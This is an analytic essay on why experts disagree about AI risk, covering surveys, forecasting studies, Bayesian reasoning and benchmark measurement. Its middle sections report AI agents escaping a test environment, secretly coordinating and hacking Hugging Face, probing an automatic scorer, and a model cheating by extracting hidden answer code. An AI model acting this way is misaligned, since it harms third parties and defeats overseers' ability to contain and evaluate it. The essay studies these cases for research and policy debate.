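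Fisher and Severini say that none of the answers can be proved scientifically. For the third question this is too strong, because evidence can count for or against an answer without proving it. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks growth usually flattens into an S-curve, fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now around 92%. On the other side, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year just to keep progress steady. *AI 2027* describes a world in which AI supplies far more effort than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the calculation and still expect slow change, because they think much of what holds society back isn't a shortage of research.

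### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such worldviews in a survey. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

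These clusters are looser than the labels suggest. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Some of the links between answers can also be explained without a frame. For example, someone who thinks AI systems will have no goals has a good reason to think they won't resist a shutdown.

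Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

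Some respondents then read a short warning about advanced AI or other technologies, and others read a short, ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. But reading for less than five minutes is a weak test of whether arguments can change minds, and only 87 people continued to the last third of the survey afterwards. The comparison between professions is even weaker. All nine average scores for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests they came from about seven people, and most of the safety researchers belonged to the same fellowship programme as Field.

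### Where podcast arguments diverge

The survey can't show where two opposing arguments diverge. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to look for this in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each guest's arguments about AI into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For those pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

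| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, disagree in a typical way. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

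In the debate over AI companions, by contrast, values seemed to matter more. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute figures showing that chatbots reduce loneliness but doubted that an artificial friend provides what lonely people are missing. The sample for that debate was too small to establish the difference statistically.

The method has weaknesses. One host chose all the guests, and most of the paired speakers never answered each other. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models supplied. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but deciding which of two people's premises conflict takes more judgment than extracting them. Still, the result fits the claim that frames determine what evidence means. People who accept much the same facts draw different conclusions because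 they have different ideas about what causes what.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examined whether opponents who talk at length can find and remove such differences. The discussions took place in April and May 2023, and *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists.

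For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end they could summarise each other's arguments well, but the concerned group's median forecast had only fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little influence on even the concerned group's small change. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because AI risk had started to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

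The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers could narrow their disagreement. The best was whether ARC Evals (now METR) would find that an AI system could gain resources, copy itself and avoid a shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

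That figure averages over the possible answers, so a crux with a small average effect could still change many minds if the answer were one people considered unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a participant who starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average out to 25%, as they must if she is consistent.

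The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including very low well-being and a large fall in population. The median estimate was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about speed, but both the period and the list of disasters changed, so it isn't clear how much each change narrowed the gap.

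The study is small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how often experts in general change their minds. Opinion also overlapped with profession, since nearly all the sceptics were professional-grade generalists and all the worried people were specialists, many of whom were recruited through the funder's contacts. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

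### How agreement on the facts can widen the gap

None of this requires anybody to be irrational. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, can drive people apart even when they accept the same fact:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose A and B are considering the claim that people will lose control of advanced AI, and they learn that an AI agent has escaped from a test. (The numbers are invented.) A starts with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. He thinks the chance of an escape was 40% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. His odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

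B starts at 0.2. She thinks careless testing would lead to an escape 30% of the time whether or not the claim is true. Her ratio is 1, so she stays at 0.2. The gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.6, although they agree about what happened and neither made an arithmetic mistake.

The rule doesn't determine whether A or B has the right ratio. Each takes it from a model of how AI systems and laboratories work, and one of those models may be badly wrong. To make progress, they would have to argue about what causes escapes rather than whether this one was serious. They could check, for instance, whether agents also escape from tests that are set up carefully.

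### When opinions have to merge

More evidence often brings people's views closer together. If B accepted A's ratio of 4, then after three separate escapes A's probability would be 0.98 and B's would be 0.94. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless series of events and update by Bayes' rule, and neither assigns zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Then each should be certain that the two sets of predictions about the rest of the series will become arbitrarily close.

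The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose A and B are both completely sure of their percentages, and agents escape in 6 of 20 similar tests. A expected about 8 escapes if the claim is true and 2 if it is false. Because 6 is closer to 8, A's probability that the claim is true rises to 0.93. B expected 6 either way, so hers stays at 0.2. The theorem doesn't apply to them because each is certain of a long-run escape rate that the other has ruled out.

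Sensible people would be less sure of their percentages, but they might still disagree. In 2016 Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about how the evidence relates to the claim can leave a large disagreement, which more evidence of the same kind will not remove. With enough tests, A and B would both learn that agents escape about 30% of the time, and they would make the same predictions about the next hundred tests. They could still disagree about whether a rate of 30% means that people will eventually lose control.

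Blackwell and Dubins's result also puts no limit on how long it may take for opinions to converge. Experts on AI risk have few events to learn from, and the outcome they most disagree about may happen only once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion was a test of this kind outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing its models on cybersecurity tasks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders knew little at first. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quoted the policy researcher Helen Toner asking the company to share far more.

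Alexander called the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI system pursuing success in ways its makers didn't intend, which *AI 2027* had predicted such training would produce. He also listed points on the other side, including that safeguards had been disabled and that OpenAI may have set up its test environment badly. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun took the incident as the latest in a series of OpenAI warnings that advertise how powerful its products are. He didn't deny the hacking, and said language models were getting quite good at finding security flaws.

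Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, agreed with parts of both. He thought the company's report read like marketing and took some comfort that the system was only cheating on a test, but he still wanted the incident to be a wake-up call. Komaitis (2026), in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, argued that the focus on alignment and containment risked missing a more important lesson. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrowed the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined it for failures that complex systems are bound to have eventually.

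In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offered a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The incident is awkward for one part of their original thesis, which holds that risks arise when people deploy AI and not while they develop it. OpenAI said the model involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release, yet the attack hit another company. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that running an agent near a working network is already a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security measures would have stopped the attack. But if that counts as deployment, then deployment can begin before there is any product, and the slow stages of adoption offer less protection than they seemed to.

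### Who changed their mind?

Ajeya Cotra helped METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigate the Hugging Face attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong. She had expected a few separate escapes, but the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She had also assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, when most were looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked. She now judges the incident, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". But she was already worried about AI, so the new facts strengthened her existing view.

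Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects other reactions. Altman said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to pace AI development. By Alexander's account, the economist Tyler Cowen took the limited damage as a reason to worry less. Alexander compared this to feeling reassured about a hurricane because its first cloud had brought only light rain. Alexander expects later incidents to be worse, so he learned almost nothing from the same limited damage.

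Alexander barely changed his view. He wrote that it was "hard for me to inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this", because he had expected something of the kind. Thickstun wasn't surprised by the hacking either. An event can therefore leave the views of people on opposite sides unchanged, for different reasons. Kokotajlo did become more hopeful that humanity would survive, but because of an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development.

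People sometimes rejected interpretations that suited their own side. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI risk, warned others who share his concerns that the break-in did not show that current alignment techniques were failing. He suspected OpenAI had never applied them to some of the models involved. If he is right, the break-in would have been about as likely whether or not the techniques work, so it is little evidence either way.

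Nobody mentioned here switched camps, but factual mistakes didn't last long. In July, Alexander and Marcus, who disagree about a great deal, both thought the agents were trying to get the answers, and the investigation corrected that within weeks. Alexander had also guessed that the unreleased model was GPT-6, but withdrew the guess when OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part.

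### Civilisations or reward hacking

Some of the argument was about words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the two long reports on the attack as the rise and fall of AI "civilizations", with conspiracies, sacrifices and deaths. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, pointed out that neither report used the word "civilizations". She preferred OpenAI's explanation, which included extreme persistence and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing what the designers wanted). She also thought Patel's story drew attention away from the people at OpenAI who had failed to act on earlier warnings. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, made a similar complaint and credited the neuroscientist Anil Seth with alerting him to the problem.

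Patel's language suggests feelings for which there is no evidence, but that doesn't settle what the agents did. Cotra, who had seen the records, reports that agents often helped others when it did nothing for their own task, and that some agreed to risk failing so that the group could learn something. Saying that each agent was pursuing its own score leaves out this behaviour. The models might have picked up the habit in training, which would require neither loyalty nor a civilisation. Researchers could test that idea, and it would be worth testing under either description.

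### Money, temperament, friends and knowledge

Thickstun explained OpenAI's account by its interests, and Hugging Face had interests too. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for 100 million dollars and presented the episode as a victory for the freely downloadable models his company hosts. Others explain the views of whole camps this way. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some people who warn about AI of being executives who hope regulation will protect them from competitors. From the other side, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

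Incentives affect what companies announce and how they word it. But they are too flexible to explain what experts believe, since critics can find a selfish motive for both alarm and calm. They can also suggest the wrong conclusion. Alexander argued that OpenAI would not have invented an incident that led it to pause training, though he promised to admit he was wrong if the pause turned out to have another cause. Incentives also can't easily explain why the forecasters of 2023 continued to disagree so widely, because the study quoted them anonymously and they had little to gain by pretending to hold views they didn't.

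Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, saying he worries partly because he is "mildly depressed". He may be right about himself, but none of these studies measured mood. An explanation based on temperament would also have to account for why the two groups' forecasts were so much closer when the question covered a thousand years.

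The evidence for the influence of peers is better. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information than that they simply follow their friends. That would be reasonable, but it would make agreement within a camp weaker evidence than it looks, like agreement between measurements that share an error.

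Experts also disagree partly because they know different things, but how much this matters depends on what they are missing. Field's respondents often hadn't met the main safety arguments, and some might worry more if they had. The sceptics of 2023 spent 80 hours on those arguments and could repeat them accurately, yet their median moved by 0.02 percentage points. Cotra changed her view of the attack within weeks because she saw records that few others had seen. New facts seem to have changed minds more than familiar arguments did, though one investigator is hardly a fair comparison with 11 forecasters.

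The 2023 groups also began from different comparisons, and this is where frames explain most. Someone who compares AI with earlier inventions will expect years of delay and repair, and will probably see a break-in as a fault to fix. Someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species will see the same break-in as an early sign of how such a species behaves. Both comparisons are partly apt, and neither can be settled by looking up a fact. People can still argue over them feature by feature, for example by asking whether AI agents keep pursuing a goal after being told to stop, as a rival species would but a power station would not.

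## How much of an AI measurement is chosen by the measurer

People who disagree about what AI is can still agree to test it, so better measurement might replace much of the argument between their frames. METR's chart of time horizons has had more attention than any other measurement of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors search it for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, or for confirmation of what they already believe. Whether the chart can correct those beliefs depends on how much of it reflects METR's choices and how much reflects what the models did.

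### From tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. When it has no reliable times, it often uses an expert's estimate. A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

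METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Someone who can easily spot and discard bad work may care more about the 50% figure than someone who can't.

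In March, METR (2026) examined how much its modelling choices affect its results. It found a flaw in which better performance can shorten the measured horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and when METR replaced those failures with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public, which a model might have seen in training, gave a horizon of about 7 hours. But most reasonable alternatives gave results within the published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. METR thinks the selection of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

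Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. If those people were all half as fast as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the order of the models and the growth rate would stay the same. A bias that grew with task length would also distort the growth rate.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without METR's assumption about how difficulty rises with human time, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore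 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no known measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. If Lewis is right, comparing GPT-5 with an earlier model would not settle whether it was a big leap, whichever model is chosen.

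### A model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

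| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard rule of counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense for anyone who wants the work done, since a stolen answer is not working software. But it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing, but it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes would help someone worried about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, who would want to know how much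 a model can achieve by breaking rules.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and the model's scores on other benchmarks, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research. OpenAI supplied those scores, so they are not a fully independent check. All three estimates are at least three times the 214 minutes that METR had published for GPT-5, though the interval under the standard rule overlaps GPT-5's. The high rate of detected cheating is also a finding, and it does not depend on how METR scores the attempts.

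### Is memory part of the model?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

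ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every model the same minimal interface in its standard harness, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A newer harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirmed that the settings matter a great deal. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result in the standard harness.

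ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI wants tests to match the way people use its products. They disagree about whether memory belongs to the model or to the harness around it. Comparing the models with people doesn't settle this, because the human testers could remember their own reasoning but had no scratch pad.

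Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol even in the standard harness, scoring 62.7% against 7.8%. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, beside Sol's 7.8% without a warning. That comparison inflated the gap to 92 points, from 55 in the standard harness. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI based on either score, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and much of the real world does not.

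### What counts as the same product

Companies sell access to their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared ways of measuring how fast the price per token fell between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that follows each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. But companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, and the index doesn't count that improvement. When Zhu adjusted for the models' ability, the price fell by about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%.

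The adjustment needs a scale of ability, which Zhu built from benchmark scores. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. Of the nine that Zhu could test, six behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged but lowered one estimate of the annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. The index depends on the distances between models on the scale, which can change a lot even when their order stays the same.

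Across six combinations of reasonable choices, Zhu's central estimates of the price decline range from 29% to 59% a year. All six are higher than the 7% from following existing models, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them include no decline at all. In Zhu's main estimate, the entire decline came in 2025.

A lower price per token doesn't necessarily make a finished task cheaper, because some models use many more tokens than others. Zhu made three estimates of the yearly change in the price per completed task, each with a different starting month. They were a rise of 36%, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%. The uncertainty interval for each estimate includes no change, so the data don't establish a trend or show that the answer depends on the starting month. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the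 earlier months. Zhu reported a per-task result in the first version of the paper but later withdrew it.

Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's figures can't be used to test this estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that the cost frontier is based on.

### How benchmarks became the standard

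AI researchers once used measurement to get past an argument between frames. Koch and Peterson (2024) describe how in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews, archives and publication data. Until the late 1980s, the field judged progress much as other sciences do, through peer review and theoretical debate. Its camps argued unproductively about what intelligence was, and projects disappointed their funders, who withdrew their money. The American government then pushed researchers towards tasks with measurable results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a central role in this change. A benchmark of this kind sets a common task, gives everyone the same data, scores the answers and ranks the systems publicly. Researchers could then see whose system worked better without first agreeing on a theory of the mind.

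Koch and Peterson credit benchmarking with much of AI's later success, but they think it led the field to favor predictive accuracy over other things scientists value, such as explanation and efficiency. This suited deep learning, whose accuracy rises as developers add data and computing power, and other approaches declined. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes their remark that when only record scores bring prestige, the safest choice is to improve a proven method. We can't tell from their history what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same funding. They also say that large datasets and better computers helped deep learning, so benchmarks were not the only cause of its dominance. Still, a shared test settled which systems scored best and gave researchers little opportunity to argue about whether the scores measured the right thing.

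Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks don't measure usefulness. Their example is the bar exam, which tests legal knowledge much more than the skills lawyers use with clients. METR's own results partly support them. It reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests of work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring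 philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and said the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart implies. He also says that the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. Such workplace data comes closer to measuring usefulness than a benchmark does, but it depends on other choices, such as which work employees give to AI and what they count as success.

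### When stating the choice is enough

A measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective. METR chose to count cheating as failure, but once it had fixed and stated that rule, the figure of 11.3 hours depended on what GPT-5.6 Sol did. The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours don't contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions. People still have to argue about which question matters for their purpose, since testing can't settle that, but this argument is much narrower than one about whether AI is a normal technology.

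Some choices are mistakes. The first version of Zhu's paper included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply that month, but the median price change was zero among models priced in both July and August. The drop came from the change of source, so Zhu ended the main analysis in July. Zhu made that decision after seeing the August result, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but Zhu discloses the timing and also reports the figures with August included.

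Stating the choice is not enough once the tasks no longer cover the ability being measured. The suite that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol had no task longer than 30 hours, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours extends a curve beyond the evidence. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR's longer tasks should help for a while, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure".

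Outsiders also need enough of the evidence to check the result. In a 5 November report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, METR disclosed the choices that might have inflated the figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR on much of the rest.

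## What scored forecasts can and cannot test

METR's figures describe models that already exist, so people can decide what a figure means after they have seen it, whereas forecasters have to commit to a prediction before they know the outcome. If a frame misleads the people who hold it, they should forecast worse than others, and a long enough record should show this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts' forecasts in the 1980s. As Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock had noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next.

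### How to score a probability

A single outcome can't refute a 60% forecast. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that people can average over many forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

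Suppose Ann gives each of ten events a 90% chance and Ben gives each a 70% chance. If seven of them happen, Ann scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25 and Ben scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. Ann was on the right side seven times out of ten, but she was so overconfident that she did no better than someone who said 50% every time. If nine of the events happen, Ann does better, scoring 0.09 to Ben's 0.13. A person who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70%, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

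When seven of the ten events happen, Ben is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events he rates at 70% happen 70% of the time. But he gave the same probability to the events that happened and the ones that didn't. Someone who gave 90% to the first group and 10% to the second would score 0.01. Researchers call the ability to separate the two groups discrimination.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so they are useful mainly for comparing people who answered the same ones. The Forecasting Research Institute now converts them to a Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that 50% on this index is as good as guessing coin-flip odds and 100% is perfect foresight. The conversion doesn't change the rankings.

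### Hedgehogs and foxes

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 82,000 probability estimates over nearly two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible answers, for example that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. His summary was that the average expert did about as well as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not happen.

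He also gave the experts a questionnaire about how they thought, which asked, for example, whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right. He used the answers to place them on a scale from hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, to foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. He borrowed both types from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination, and hedgehogs did worst when they made long-range forecasts about their own specialities.

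By Tetlock's measure, the best human forecasters accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best statistical models accounted for 47%. The foxes' advantage over hedgehogs in discrimination must therefore have been smaller than the models' advantage over foxes.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in 2007 that Tetlock had asked only hard questions, on which experts disagree, and that experts would have looked much better if he had included easy ones. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates by a wide margin. Defenders of hedgehogs can also argue that false alarms are worth accepting to catch a rare disaster, whereas a Brier score counts false alarms and misses equally. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores for the difficulty of the questions and for the mistakes that experts most wanted to avoid. This narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not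 generally close it. His study is good evidence that people who rely heavily on one frame forecast worse. But he could not assign people to be hedgehogs, so it doesn't establish that relying on one frame causes the worse forecasts. It also doesn't show which frames are wrong.

Tetlock later helped run larger tournaments, which identified the superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen and which would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

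### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity and paid bonuses to those who persuaded others. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, while the median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds.

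Some of the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters may come from who joined and who stayed. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, as did 19% of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

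| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad question, the specialists' forecast of 8.6% and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% would earn terrible Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95. But the specialists considered the result 3.7 times as likely, and that likelihood ratio is a reason to put more trust in their view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests would give about 65, which is far too high, because the same advances in AI probably raised the scores on all four.

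Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 4.50 and the median specialist 3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions. A general assumption that the world changes slowly would explain why they did better on carbon capture and worse on AI.

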